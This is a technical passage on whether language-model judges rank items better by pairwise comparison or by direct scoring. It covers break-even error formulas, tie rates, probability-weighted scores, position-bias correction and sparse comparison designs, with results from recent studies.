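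Comparisons reach that 64% only when the two items are almost equal. The share falls to 44% when their latent scores differ by σ, and to 13% when they differ by 2σ. The derivation also assumes that replacing graded answers with yes/no answers changes the error only by a constant factor. Shah and colleagues conjectured this, and Lee and Courtade confirmed one direction of the conjecture in *Minimax Bounds for Generalized Pairwise Comparisons*.

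For nearly equal items, the error from n comparisons is therefore about 1.57 × dσ²/(2n), or 0.79 × dσ²/n. Scoring has an error of dσ_c²/n. With the same number of calls, comparing wins if

σ² < 1.27 σ_c²

However, assuming equal numbers of calls favours comparing, because each comparison includes the text of two items. For the same amount of item text, the user could collect twice as many scores, which halves the limit to 0.64. In general, the limit is 1.27 times the ratio of a score's price to a comparison's price. In the earlier example with Claude Fable 5.2, a score cost 1.2 cents and a comparison 1.6 cents, so the limit is 0.95.

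The rule agrees with the data-processing argument when a judge compares two items by scoring each independently and subtracting. The variances of the two scores add, so σ² is 2σ_c², well above the limit. If the two impressions have correlation r, and the judge perceives each item as precisely in both formats, Thurstone's formula gives σ² = 2(1 − r)σ_c². Comparing then tells you more than scoring for the same number of calls if r is above 0.36, and for the same amount of item text if r is above 0.68.

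It also shows why the error rates from Mechanical Turk don't establish that a comparison tells you more than a score. Each "scoring" error in those experiments comes from subtracting two noisy scores. If direct comparisons have fewer errors than that, this shows only that σ² is less than 2σ_c², according to the 2016 journal version of the paper. Comparisons could meet that condition without meeting the stricter limit of 1.27.

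The revised error rates allow a rough estimate of σ²/σ_c² for the five tasks with right answers. If every pair of circles differed by the same amount, that difference would be 1.55σ based on the 6% error rate for comparisons, and 0.95 × √2σ_c based on the 17% rate for scores. The ratio of the variances would then be 2 × (0.95/1.55)², or 0.75. If the differences are instead normally distributed across pairs, the same error rates imply a ratio of 0.21.

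| Task | σ²/σ_c² if all differences are equal | σ²/σ_c² if differences vary normally | Better format at equal calls (limit 1.27) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 0.75 | 0.21 | Comparing |
| Pitch of piano notes | 0.86 | 0.64 | Comparing |
| Ages from photographs | 1.44 | 1.07 | Depends on the assumption |
| Spelling mistakes | 1.27 | 1.25 | Too close to call |
| Distances between cities | 1.56 | 1.33 | Scoring |

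Each task has only a few hundred answers, so a change of two or three percentage points in an error rate could move several of these ratios across the limit. The old figure of 46% for distances would have given a ratio of about 0.02 or less, which would have clearly favored comparing.

### A worked case and a pilot

Suppose a user has 21 proposals to judge on a nine-point scale. The judge's noise variance is 1 for scores and 0.8 for comparisons, measured on the same scale. Comparing every pair once takes 210 calls. If the proposals are close in quality, the squared error is about 0.79 × 21 × 0.8/210 = 0.063, so the typical error is about 0.25 points.

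| What the user holds equal | Scores per proposal | Typical error of scoring | Typical error of comparing every pair once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls | 10 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| Money, at the Fable 5.2 prices above | 13.3 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Proposal text | 20 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

Comparing takes fewer calls than scoring and is slightly cheaper, but it is more expensive if the text of the proposals accounts for nearly all of the cost, as it would with long proposals and one-word answers.

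To find the two variances, Shah and colleagues recommend first collecting a few answers in each format to questions with known answers. For the scores, the user could have the judge score 50 proposals of known quality once each, fit a straight line relating the scores to the known quality, and measure how far the scores scatter around it. The user then has to divide the scatter by the slope of the line, because a judge that answers 7 every time has no scatter but its scores contain no information. If a true difference of one point moves the scores by only half a point, this doubles the scatter and quadruples the variance.

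For the comparisons, the user could choose 200 pairs in which one proposal is known to be a point better. If the better proposal wins 87% of the time, then under a normal curve one point equals 1.13σ, so σ is about 0.89 and σ² is about 0.79.

A pilot of this size would have a standard error of about 20% for each variance and almost 30% for their ratio. That is barely precise enough to distinguish a ratio of 0.8 from the limit of 1.27, and not precise enough to distinguish 0.8 from 0.95 or 0.64. The pilot also takes 250 calls, more than the job itself, so it makes sense only for much larger sets or for a task that the user will repeat.

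Using many different proposals is better than scoring a few repeatedly, because repeated calls share the model's biases. Those shared biases also make the formula for scoring too optimistic. Comparisons have the same weakness if the model overrates a proposal against every opponent. But a mistake that arises with only one opponent affects just one of a proposal's 20 comparisons, and the other 19 dilute it.

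## Do language models judge better by comparing or by scoring?

The break-even rule treats the error in a score as random noise around the right value. Language models also introduce a different kind of error by giving many items the same score. If two proposals of different quality both get a 7, the scores can't show which is better. A comparison pushes the judge to choose. Experiments conflict on which format works better, mostly because that choice is better founded in some than in others.

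### Why scores tie

Licht and colleagues suspect that heaping comes partly from the text that models learn from. In one large open training set, "25 percent" appears about five million times, compared with about one million for 24 or 26 percent. A finer scale helps little because models that score from 0 to 100 tend to choose multiples of 5 or 10. In Landesberg's *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5 scored answers from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values. Liu, James and colleagues (2026) found in *JudgeMoE* that the best range changed from one judge and dataset to the next.

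Different models cluster their scores in different places. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), models graded solutions to research-level mathematics problems from 1 to 10. Alibaba's Qwen3 judges mostly gave scores near 10, while OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models used much of the scale. In *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), a study of workplace ratings, a Llama model gave nearly the same score to everything.

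Giving many items the same score leaves many pairs undecided. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), Llama 70B scored pairs of answers with a known preference on a five-point scale. It gave the preferred answer a higher score in 50.1% of pairs, an equal score in 42.5%, and a lower score in 7.4%.

*PersEvalBench* (2026) tested both formats on 403 pairs of answers, each with one answer that uses a person's history appropriately and one that doesn't. When five judges scored every answer from 1 to 5, they gave the appropriate answer the higher score in 63.0% of pairs, the same score in 35.9%, and the lower score in 1.1%. When the same judges compared the two answers directly, they chose the appropriate one 89.0% of the time, but they also chose the wrong one about ten times as often as they had when scoring.

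Someone who has to pick from a tied pair can only toss a coin, so a fair test counts each tie as half right. If the judge ties a share t of the pairs and is right on a share a of the others, then

accuracy = (1 − t) × a + t/2

For the scores in *PersEvalBench*, t is 0.359 and a is 0.983, which gives an accuracy of 81%. Comparing is still 8 points better.

Most early studies also favoured comparing. *Who can we trust?* (2026) cites work from 2023 and 2024 in which comparisons were more stable than scores and closer to human judgement. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) describes a 2024 test of judging the difficulty of 658 reading-comprehension questions. ChatGPT-3.5 reached a Spearman correlation of 0.404 by comparing the questions and 0.183 by scoring them directly. Those models are long out of date, and newer studies disagree with each other.

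### When ties hide a real difference

Landesberg obtained both results in a single study. It deals with a common task, in which a judge picks the best of several answers to the same prompt. The measure of success is recovery, the share of the gain from perfect selection over random choice that the judge's selection achieves:

recovery = (judge's pick − random pick) / (best item − random pick)

Each term is an average quality. Suppose four answers have qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68, so a random pick averages 0.74. A judge that gives all four the same score recovers nothing. A judge that picks the best answer half the time and the second-best the other half recovers about 37%.

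The main data are 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on models' answers. Each prompt has four answers of similar quality, and each answer has a reference rating. GPT-5's scores had an overall correlation of 0.47 with the reference ratings, which many users would accept, but picking answers by those scores recovered only 21.0%. Much of the correlation came from prompts on which all the answers were good or all were poor, which doesn't help in choosing among them. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation was 0.27. GPT-5 also tied 66.5% of the pairs, while the reference ratings tied 16.1%. Rescaling the scores can't break these ties, because equal scores would still be equal afterward.

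Landesberg then had GPT-5 judge 7,000 pairs of answers both by scoring and by comparing. Ties fell from 59.8% with scoring to 3.9% with comparison, even though the comparison prompt allowed them. Recovery rose from 21.1% to 61.2%, and accuracy, with ties counted as half right, rose from 60.5% to 80.6%.

Nearly all of that gain came from breaking ties. Excluding each format's ties, scores agreed with the reference on 75.2% of pairs and comparisons on 81.1%. By the formula above, raising the scores' agreement from 75.2% to 81.1% without removing any ties would have added only about 2 of the 20 points.

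GPT-5 could often tell tied answers apart when it compared them directly. In 3,662 pairs, it had given both answers the same score although the reference preferred one of them. Its comparisons chose the preferred answer in 78.5% of these pairs, ranging from 66.3% where the reference ratings were close to 94.1% where they were far apart.

The result changed when the judge had to choose among four answers by comparing every pair. Comparing all six pairs took six calls per prompt, while scoring took four.

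| Test | Judge | Recovery by scoring | Recovery by comparing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of two, 7,000 pairs | GPT-5 | 21.1% | 61.2% |
| Best of four, 3,741 prompts, some pairs missing | GPT-5 | 20.7% | 51.3% |
| Best of four, 40 prompts, all six pairs | GPT-5 | 79.8% | 68.6% |
| Best of four, 100 prompts, all six pairs | GPT-4.1-mini | 26.2% | 12.3% |

In the two tests with all six pairs, scoring did better than comparing and used less than half as many tokens. With GPT-5, scoring used 180,389 tokens while comparing used 370,950. With GPT-4.1-mini, the counts were 199,087 and 478,549.

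These results are compatible, because comparing can only recover what the scores have lost. On the 40 prompts, GPT-5's scores recovered 79.8%, almost four times as much as in the main benchmark. Ties and all other errors together accounted for the remaining 20 points or so, so comparing could improve the result only a little and could still introduce new mistakes. That doesn't explain the result for GPT-4.1-mini, whose scores left plenty of room for improvement. Its comparisons were apparently not accurate enough to improve on them.

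Picking the best of four answers from six verdicts is also harder than picking the better of two from one verdict. If the judge contradicts itself, two or three answers can again tie for the most wins, which happens in 32 of the 64 possible combinations of six two-way verdicts. With six calls for six pairs, the judge also saw each pair in only one order, so any position bias remained in the results.

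The evidence on the two sides isn't equally strong. The test on 7,000 pairs is large, although 500 of them set a normal answer against a deliberately unhelpful one, which raised the overall recovery. The test on 40 prompts is a pilot. In it, using only four of the six comparisons recovered 73.2%, more than using all six, so chance can evidently move the results by several points. The second row of the table covers thousands of prompts, but almost none of them have all six comparisons.

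### Averaging over the possible scores

Two items can have the same score even though the model's calculations distinguished them. Before a model writes a number, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The usual procedure keeps one number, normally the most likely, and discards the rest. Probability-weighted scoring averages over all the points of the scale:

score = Σ s × P(s) / Σ P(s)

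Here s takes each value on the scale, such as 1 to 9, and P(s) is the probability of the token for that number. The division corrects for any probability the model gave to tokens outside the scale.

Proposals B and C in the earlier example both scored 7. Suppose the model's probabilities for scores of 6, 7 and 8 were 10%, 60% and 30% for B, and 30%, 60% and 10% for C. The most likely score is 7 for both, but the probability-weighted averages are 7.2 and 6.8. Calculating them requires no extra calls. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that the average consistently beat the most likely answer, and Liu and colleagues found that it usually did.

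Licht and colleagues tested whether weighted scoring can match comparing. Five open-weight models judged survey answers about immigration for fear, campaign advertisements for negativity, and statements in congressional hearings for grandstanding. The study checked their judgments against latent scores fitted to human comparisons. Comparing gave better measurements than plain scoring, but weighted scoring with five worked examples in the prompt matched or beat comparing at ranking the texts. The table shows the results for Qwen-2.5-72B with five examples in both formats.

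| Texts | Agreement with human comparisons, comparing / weighted scoring | Spearman correlation, comparing / weighted scoring | Typical error in the scores, comparing / weighted scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear in survey answers | 77% / 77% | 0.84 / 0.87 | 0.16 / 0.20 |
| Negativity of advertisements | 81% / 81% | 0.87 / 0.92 | 0.19 / 0.17 |
| Grandstanding in hearings | 67% / 67% | 0.56 / 0.66 | 0.19 / 0.29 |

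Weighted scoring gave a better ranking than comparing on all three sets, even though the reference came from comparisons, which could have favoured comparing. Its advantage was larger for a small model. Llama-3.1-8B ranked the hearing statements with a correlation of 0.61 by weighted scoring and 0.36 by comparing. However, comparing had the smaller error on two of the three sets (last column).

Scoring also took far fewer calls, one for each of the 334 survey answers. The human data contain 6,489 pairs of those answers, and comparing them all would take 25,956 calls because Licht and colleagues showed each pair in four versions.

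Weighting helps only if the model spreads its probability over several numbers. Llama-3.3-70B gave its most likely score such a high probability that the average hardly differed from it, and its scores for the advertisements remained bunched around three values. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* reports that models that reason before answering also often put nearly all the probability on one score, which makes the average almost equal to the most likely score. A user may therefore have to choose between a judge that reasons and one whose probabilities are informative.

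The method also can't be used without the probabilities, and many commercial services return none or only a few. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) describes a service that returns only those of the 20 most likely tokens. When Licht and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o under the same limit, at least one of the nine possible scores was usually missing for more than 90% of the texts. The missing scores are unlikely ones, so leaving them out may not change the average much, and GPT-4o's results were comparable to those of the open models.

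In that case, a user can ask for the score several times and average the answers, which approximates the weighted score if the service varies its answers at random. This is expensive because it takes many calls. In the example of B and C, the scores from single calls have a standard deviation of 0.6, and the averages differ by 0.4. The user needs 18 calls per proposal for that difference to be twice its standard error, compared with one call per proposal when the probabilities are available.

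Landesberg tried five scores per answer on 500 prompts. The share of prompts with a tie for first place fell from 99% to 29%, but the accuracy of the choice rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%. Breaking a tie helps only if the small difference in scores reflects a difference in quality. Asking again only about the top two answers, and only when they were close, reached 51.0% accuracy with 7.7 calls per prompt instead of 20.

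### A test with its rules fixed in advance

*Ordinal Credit Assignment* (Yu, 2026) studies how to train programs by trial and error using only comparisons, and one part tests whether a language model compares more reliably than it scores. Researchers who try many judges and prompts can unintentionally report the combination that favours their conclusion, so Yu wrote down the test and the decision rule before collecting the data.

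Two Google models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and the weaker Flash-Lite, scored 2,046 short descriptions of simulated spacecraft landings from 0 to 10. The descriptions included physical quantities, engine use and the outcome. The models also compared 823 pairs of descriptions in both orders. The simulator's reward determined the right answer, and ties counted as half right.

| Judge | Accuracy by scoring | Accuracy by comparing | Pairs with tied scores | Advantage of comparing on the same pairs (95% interval) |
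|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 57.1% | 65.2% | 47% | 8.2 points (5.3 to 11.2) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 55.3% | 66.0% | 50% | 9.9 points (6.2 to 13.6) |

Both judges did better by comparing than by scoring, and the margins were too large to put down to chance. Flash, the stronger judge, was slightly worse at scoring than the weaker one because its scores clustered at the extremes. It gave 274 descriptions a 0 and 731 a 9, together almost half of all the items.

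Ties again account for much of the difference. The table implies that when two items received different scores, the scores ranked them correctly about 63% of the time for Flash-Lite and about 61% for Flash, which is much closer to the accuracy of comparing. Yu used plain scores, so the test doesn't show whether weighting them by probability would have eliminated the difference.

Both formats had low accuracy partly because the reference, the simulator's scoring, was flawed. The models had to judge how well the craft came to rest on its pad. When one craft had come to rest and another had run out of time, the models agreed with the simulator only 62% to 66% of the time. In 76% of those timeouts, the craft was already standing still on both legs, but it got no landing bonus because its engines were still firing slightly. The prompt didn't mention that condition. When one craft had crashed and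 the other hadn't, the models were almost always right.

Comparing was 10 to 15 points more accurate than scoring when items clearly differed, but every format was close to chance when the true difference was very small. In a later training run, Flash-Lite compared pairs of crashes and got 53% of the nearly equal pairs right. Yu added speeds and leg contact to the descriptions, which raised accuracy on clearly different crashes from 74% to 78% but left accuracy on the close pairs at chance.

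### When the comparison rewards the wrong thing

A judge that must choose between two similar items will look for any difference, and the easiest one to find may be irrelevant. Jeong, Park and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Comparative Trap* that comparing therefore strengthens a model's existing biases, such as a preference for long answers and an authoritative tone. Those features stand out less when the judge sees only one answer, because it has nothing to contrast them with.

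They tested this on ordinary pairs of answers and on 319 adversarial pairs, in which the worse answer looks polished but doesn't do what the user asked. In the table, the scores on both sets are weighted by probability.

| Judge | Ordinary pairs, comparing / scoring | Adversarial pairs, comparing / scoring |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 88.0% / 75.7% | 36.1% / 52.4% |
| GPT-4 | 95.8% / 88.6% | 77.7% / 82.8% |
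| GPT-4o-mini | 96.1% / 91.9% | 68.0% / 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 93.9% / 90.2% | 85.9% / 87.8% |

Comparing was more accurate than scoring on ordinary pairs with every judge, but less accurate on adversarial pairs. GPT-3.5 did worse than a coin toss when it compared adversarial pairs, which means that the polish was misleading it. The gap between the two methods on these pairs shrank from 16 points for GPT-3.5 to 2 for GPT-4o. All four models date from 2024 or earlier, so the exact figures are out of date, but the pattern suggests that better judges are harder to mislead in this way.

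The left-hand column also limits what Licht and colleagues found, because weighted scoring did worse than comparing on ordinary answers. Weighting may still have narrowed the gap, which was 4 points in the table. When Jeong and colleagues used plain scores on another set of ordinary answers, GPT-4o's comparisons matched human verdicts 69.4% of the time and its scores only 52.3%, a gap of about 17 points. The sets differ in other ways too, including whether people could declare a tie, so weighting may not explain the whole difference between the two gaps.

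The judges often identified the flaw in an answer and chose that answer anyway. Jeong and colleagues read the reasoning behind 100 wrong comparisons, and 64 correctly described what was wrong with the worse answer. In one case, the user had asked for a single example of artificial intelligence. One answer described a robotic vacuum cleaner, and the other listed applications in medicine, finance and transport. GPT-3.5 preferred the list for its breadth.

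To fix this, they had the judge write an assessment of each answer on its own, then compare the two answers with both assessments in view. This raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on the adversarial pairs from 36% to 54%, but GPT-4o's only from 85.9% to 86.2%. Each assessment can be reused in every comparison involving that item, so N items need only N extra calls.

*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of adding irrelevant features to answers. The researchers took pairs of answers that four open-weight models had already judged and rewrote the losing answer to sound more assertive, elaborate or flattering. They told the rewriting model to leave the facts unchanged, including any mistakes. The rewriting overturned the original verdict in about 35% of cases when the judges compared answers and about 9% when they scored them. The three kinds of rewriting had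 almost the same effect, and larger judges were no more resistant than small ones. Llama-3.3-70B changed its verdict in 38% of comparisons, against 33% for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters.

These figures measure how often judgments changed, and not every change is an error. A clearer or more courteous answer may be better in some respects, and a judge can pick a different winner in a close pair by chance. *The Coin Flip Judge?* found that repeated comparisons often produced different winners for answers with almost identical scores. A score is also harder to change simply because it is coarse, which hides false differences as well as real ones like those it hid in Landesberg's test.

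A second experiment avoids some of these problems. Tripathi and colleagues generated answers that followed all three formatting instructions in a prompt, such as the number of paragraphs, and checked them by computer. They then changed only the style. The two versions were equally good by the criterion in the prompt, so a tie was the right verdict. When scoring, the judges gave both versions the same score in 85% to 93% of pairs. When comparing, they declared a tie only 2% to 7% of the time, even though the prompt allowed it.

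The researchers also rewrote answers that broke one or more of the instructions. When the style was plain, judges usually recognised the better answer in both formats. When the worse answer sounded assertive, comparing became much less accurate, especially if that answer broke only one or two instructions, while the accuracy of scoring barely changed. A company could exploit this to move its model up a ranking. When Tripathi and colleagues made the answers of the three lowest-ranked models more assertive, those models climbed steeply in a ranking built from comparisons and much less in one built from scores.

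### Which format suits which task

Most of the disagreement seems to come from differences in how often the scores tie, how good the judge is, how close the items are, and whether the user can see the token probabilities.

A user can count ties without knowing any right answers. Suppose comparing has an accuracy of c, and scoring is right on a share a of the pairs it separates. If a is above c, the formula for ties implies that comparing is more accurate only when the share of tied pairs is greater than

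(a − c) / (a − 0.5)

In *PersEvalBench*, where a is 98.3% and c is 89.0%, the tie-rate limit is 19%. The judges tied 35.9% of the pairs, so comparing was more accurate. If a is below c, as in Landesberg's test on 7,000 pairs, comparing is more accurate at any tie rate. This rule covers only accuracy, not the cost of the extra calls.

*Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) shows how much the tie rate can vary between models on one task. Many models gave every reply the same score, so their scores could not distinguish better replies from worse ones. But when Qwen 2.5 72B judged the coherence of replies, its scores varied and agreed with human verdicts better than its comparisons did. Its agreement beyond chance was 0.353 for scoring and 0.245 for comparing, where 1 is perfect. Over all the judges, the difference between the two formats was not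 statistically significant.

The wording of the scoring prompt matters too. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) found that scoring with a generic rubric was far less reliable than comparing, and that adding more test questions could not make up the difference. A more specific template raised the ceiling on reliability from 0.623 to 0.798. Comparing also introduced a sizeable new source of error. If scores bunch together, a better rubric is therefore worth trying before switching to comparisons.

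The effect of using a stronger judge depends on the model and the task. On one sample of 500 prompts, Landesberg found that choosing by direct scores recovered 18.6% with Llama-3.3-70B and 69.4% with GPT-5.2, which leaves much less for comparisons to add. But Gemini 3.5 Flash scored worse than the weaker model in its family, and larger open models were as easy to distract as small ones. The difference between comparing and scoring can also be modest. *Multi-Dimensional Comparative Scale Construction for Efficient Personalized Subjective Judgment in High-Traffic Applications* (2026) had two recent models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, judge 4,897 records of people's reactions to news. Depending on the measure, comparing agreed with human ratings on up to about 4 percentage points more pairs than scoring did, and in one case it had no advantage.

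Which method works better depends on how much the items differ. If they differ clearly, scores will usually separate them. If they differ moderately, the scores may tie while a comparison still finds the better one, as GPT-5 did in 78.5% of the cases where its scores tied. If they are equal on the criterion that matters, a comparison will tend to pick a winner on style. This is a particular risk when the people or models who produced the items know that a judge will compare them, because they can add features the judge favors.

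Whether comparing is better also depends on what the scores are for. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) found that comparing papers matched human ratings better than scoring them did, but this advantage disappeared after recalibration. The scores had ordered the papers about as well as the comparisons had, but at the wrong level. Someone who needs only a ranking would have gained little from the comparisons.

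If the probabilities are available, weighted scoring is worth trying first because it takes the least computation. The user can quickly tell whether it will work by checking how much probability the judge assigns to its most likely score. If that is nearly 100% for most proposals, the weighted scores will tie almost as often as the plain ones, and comparing is worth testing on a sample of the tied pairs.

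## How much precision is lost when only some pairs are compared?

Comparing every pair in a large set is rarely necessary. If the judge's answers fit a single scale fairly well, around ten comparisons per item usually give a ranking almost as accurate as one built from many more. The latent scores are less precise with fewer comparisons. How much that matters depends on the judge, because extra comparisons average out the judge's random errors but not its consistent ones.

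### A random design

The simplest method is to pick the pairs at random before any judging. With 1,000 proposals, the user shuffles them, arranges them in a ring and has the judge compare each proposal with its two neighbours, which takes 1,000 comparisons. A second shuffle gives almost every proposal two new neighbours. After five shuffles, each proposal has been compared ten times, and the first ring guarantees that the comparison graph is connected. The user then fits latent scores to all 5,000 answers at once.

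Those 5,000 comparisons cover 1% of the 499,500 pairs. Asking about each in both orders takes 10,000 calls. With Claude Fable 5.2 in the earlier pricing example, those calls would cost $160, while comparing all the pairs this way would cost $15,984.

Drawing each pair independently is riskier because some items are compared more often than others. With an average of five comparisons per item, about 7 of the 1,000 proposals would never be compared. Shuffled rings avoid this by giving every item the same number of comparisons.

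With so few comparisons, some proposals will win or lose all of theirs, and the Bradley–Terry model would give them infinite scores. The usual remedy is to penalize extreme scores slightly, which keeps them finite and has little effect on the other scores.

### How the model fills in missing pairs

As in Bradley's taste test, the fitted scores predict results for pairs that the judge never compared. If A scores one point above B and B scores one point above C, A should beat C 88% of the time.

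The inferred gap is less certain than either of the gaps it comes from. Suppose, as in the derivation of the break-even rule, that the judge reports how much better one item is, with a noise variance of σ². The gap between A and C adds up two noisy answers, so its variance is 2σ². But if every item takes part in several comparisons, many different routes connect A to C, and their errors partly cancel. In a large random design with k comparisons per item, a rough calculation gives

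squared error per item ≈ σ² × (k − 1) / (k(k − 2))

With ten comparisons per item, this is about 0.11σ². The estimated gap between two proposals that were never compared directly then has a variance of about 0.22σ², less than a quarter of the variance of a single direct answer. Inferring the gap can therefore be more reliable than asking the judge once, provided that the items lie on one scale.

The formula doesn't depend on the number of items, so a larger set needs the same number of comparisons per item to keep the same precision. Those comparisons make up a smaller share of all the pairs.

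| Comparisons per item | Typical error per item in a large set | Share of pairs, 100 items | Share of pairs, 1,000 items | Share of pairs, 10,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.52σ | 5.1% | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| 10 | 0.34σ | 10.1% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 20 | 0.23σ | 20.2% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| 40 | 0.16σ | 40.4% | 4.0% | 0.4% |

If the judge only names the better item, the errors are at least a quarter larger.

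Comparing every pair of 1,000 items would reduce the typical error to about 0.03σ. The sparse design, with ten comparisons per item, has about ten times that error but uses a hundredth of the comparisons. The effect on the ranking is much smaller than this tenfold difference. If the items' latent scores have a standard deviation of σ, scores from ten graded comparisons per item have a correlation of about 0.95 with the scores that unlimited comparisons would give.

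Even unlimited comparisons would only reveal the judge's own scale, which may differ from the truth. If the random errors are unrelated to true quality, then roughly

correlation with the truth = (correlation with the judge's own scale) × (correlation of that scale with the truth)

Extra comparisons improve only the first factor. In this example, that factor is already 0.95 with ten comparisons per item, so a judge whose own scale has a correlation of 0.5 with the truth would reach a correlation of about 0.47. Comparing every pair would raise that by only 0.03.

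### Why the shape of the comparison graph matters

Two designs with the same number of comparisons can differ greatly in precision. Shah and colleagues worked out how the error depends on which pairs are compared when the user chooses them in advance. In the best designs, the squared error summed over d items grows in proportion to d²/n, where n is the number of comparisons. In a chain, where each item is compared only with the items next to it, the sum grows at least as fast as d³/n.

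The table applies their result for graded answers to 100 items and 4,950 answers, spread evenly over the pairs in each design.

| Design | Different pairs | Typical error, relative to comparing all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 4,950 | 1.0 |
| Random, ten opponents per item | 500 | about 1.05 |
| Star: one reference item meets all the others | 99 | 1.4 |
| Two groups of 50, all pairs within each and one link between them | 2,451 | 3.7 |
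| Ring | 100 | 4.1 |
| Chain | 99 | 5.8 |

The chain does badly because the gap between the first and last items can only be estimated by adding up 99 noisy gaps, so errors accumulate. The two groups do badly because only one pair links them. Thousands of answers determine the order within each group, but if the judge gets the linking pair wrong, all 50 items in one group move up or down together relative to the other. Comparing proposals almost entirely within their own subject areas creates the same problem.

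The random design does almost as well as comparing all pairs, with only a tenth of the comparisons. It forms what graph theorists call an expander, a network in which each item has only a few links but no large group of items is nearly cut off from the rest. Random designs with several comparisons per item are almost always expanders. Shah and colleagues recommend a sparse expander when the budget is small, since comparing all pairs requires at least one answer per pair.

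The star also does well in theory, but its results depend heavily on the reference item. If that item is much better than the others, it wins nearly every comparison, and the results barely distinguish the other items. Any peculiarity in how the judge evaluates the reference item also affects every comparison.

Shah and colleagues tested five designs on Amazon Mechanical Turk: all pairs, an expander, a grid, two groups with one link, and a chain. Workers compared areas of circles, ages or distances. Each task had 140 workers, and each worker was randomly assigned to one design. The results broadly matched the theory, with all pairs giving the smallest errors and the chain the largest.

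### Getting more out of each answer

The probabilities a model assigns to its possible answers, which weighted scoring uses, can also help with comparisons because they show whether a preference is narrow or strong. *Efficient LLM Comparative Assessment* (Liusie, Fathullah and colleagues, 2024) uses these probabilities to reduce the number of comparisons.

They treat each comparison as an "expert" with an opinion about the gap between two items, in the form of a probability distribution. Multiplying all the distributions together gives a product of experts, and the best latent scores are those that make the product largest. In the simpler version, each opinion is a normal distribution. If pᵢⱼ is the judge's probability that item i is better than item j, the opinion about sᵢ − sⱼ has the mean

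α(pᵢⱼ − β)

and the same variance for every pair. The number α only sets the units, so it can be 1. For a judge without position bias, β is 0.5, so an answer of 50% means no gap.

Because the distributions are normal, the best scores are those with the smallest squared disagreement with the answers, and a single formula gives them:

ŝ = α(WᵀW)⁻¹Wᵀm

W is a table with one row per comparison. Each row has 1 for the first item in the pair, −1 for the second and 0 for all others. The list m holds the values pᵢⱼ − β. One extra row sets the overall level by fixing the score of the first item in the full set at zero. In the solution, each item's score is the average of the opponent's score plus the measured gap across its comparisons.

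For example, suppose the judge prefers A to B with probability 0.7, B to C with probability 0.6, and A to C with probability 0.7. The measured gaps are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.2. Adding the first two puts A 0.3 above C, but the direct comparison gives 0.2. The formula's estimate is 0.23. It gives the direct comparison twice as much weight because the indirect estimate combines the errors of two comparisons.

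Liusie and colleagues also adapted the Bradley–Terry model to use probabilities, so that a probability of 0.7 counts as 0.7 of a win and 0.3 of a loss. This version and the one based on the normal distribution performed almost equally well in most tests, though the normal-distribution version was sometimes poor when there were very few comparisons.

The main test used 100 news articles, each with 16 machine-written summaries. Comparing every pair of summaries for one article takes 240 calls, because the judge compares each of the 120 pairs in both orders. With 48 calls, the judge compares 24 pairs, so each summary is compared with three others on average. The table shows the Spearman correlation with human ratings for one judge, Google's FlanT5-3B.

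| Method | Uses probabilities | Allows for opponents' strength | 48 calls | All 240 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting wins | No | No | 0.341 | 0.436 |
| Bradley–Terry model | No | Yes | 0.366 | 0.436 |
| Average probability | Yes | No | 0.384 | 0.443 |
| Product of experts (Bradley–Terry version) | Yes | Yes | 0.426 | 0.443 |

With a fifth of the calls, the product of experts lost 0.017, while counting wins lost 0.095. A summary that happens to be compared with three weak ones gets too many wins, and the fitted models correct for this. When every summary is compared with every other, no correction is needed, and all four methods give nearly the same result. The product of experts lost 0.02 or less with four of the five judges. With the other judge, Mistral-7B, its score fell from 0.377 to 0.332.

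A larger share of comparisons could be skipped in bigger sets. In a test on about 1,050 machine-written stories, Mistral-7B's correlation with human ratings of coherence was 0.383 with 5N comparisons, 0.386 with 10N and 0.389 with 50N, where N is the number of stories. Across all the large tests, results changed little beyond 10N.

It is unclear how many comparisons 10N stands for. If it is the number of different pairs, the judge compared each story with 20 others and saw 1.9% of all pairs, which fits the 2% in the paper's abstract. But the caption of the results table describes 5N as each text taking part in five comparisons. In that case, 10N means the judge compared each story with ten others and saw about 1% of all pairs. Planning for 20 comparisons per story is safer.

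#### Correcting for position bias without asking twice

In most of these tests, the judge saw each pair in both orders. Liusie and colleagues also tried asking about each pair only once and correcting for position bias afterwards. With random ordering, an unbiased judge should favor the first item half the time on average. With Meta's Llama2-7B, the average probability for the first item was 0.78. Setting β to 0.78 instead of 0.5 removes this advantage, so a probability of 0.78 for the first item now means no gap between the two items. The Bradley–Terry version treats the first item's advantage as a shift of ln(0.78/0.22), or about 1.27, on the latent scale.

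For the same number of calls, asking about each pair once and correcting for position bias worked about as well as asking in both orders. It often did better when there were few comparisons, because the calls covered twice as many pairs. The correction assumes the bias is the same for every pair, while asking in both orders measures it for each pair separately.

#### Do the results apply to newer judges?

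The judges in these tests, FlanT5, Llama 2 and Mistral-7B, date from 2022 and 2023, so their correlations are weak evidence about current models. The advantage of allowing for opponents' strength comes from the arithmetic and should carry over. The benefit of using probabilities may not, because, as in weighted scoring, they can be missing or nearly all on one option. A judge with either problem needs more comparisons per item, since the product of experts then has little more information to use than the ordinary Bradley–Terry model, which lost 0.07 with 48 calls where the product of experts lost 0.017.

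### A test with newer judges

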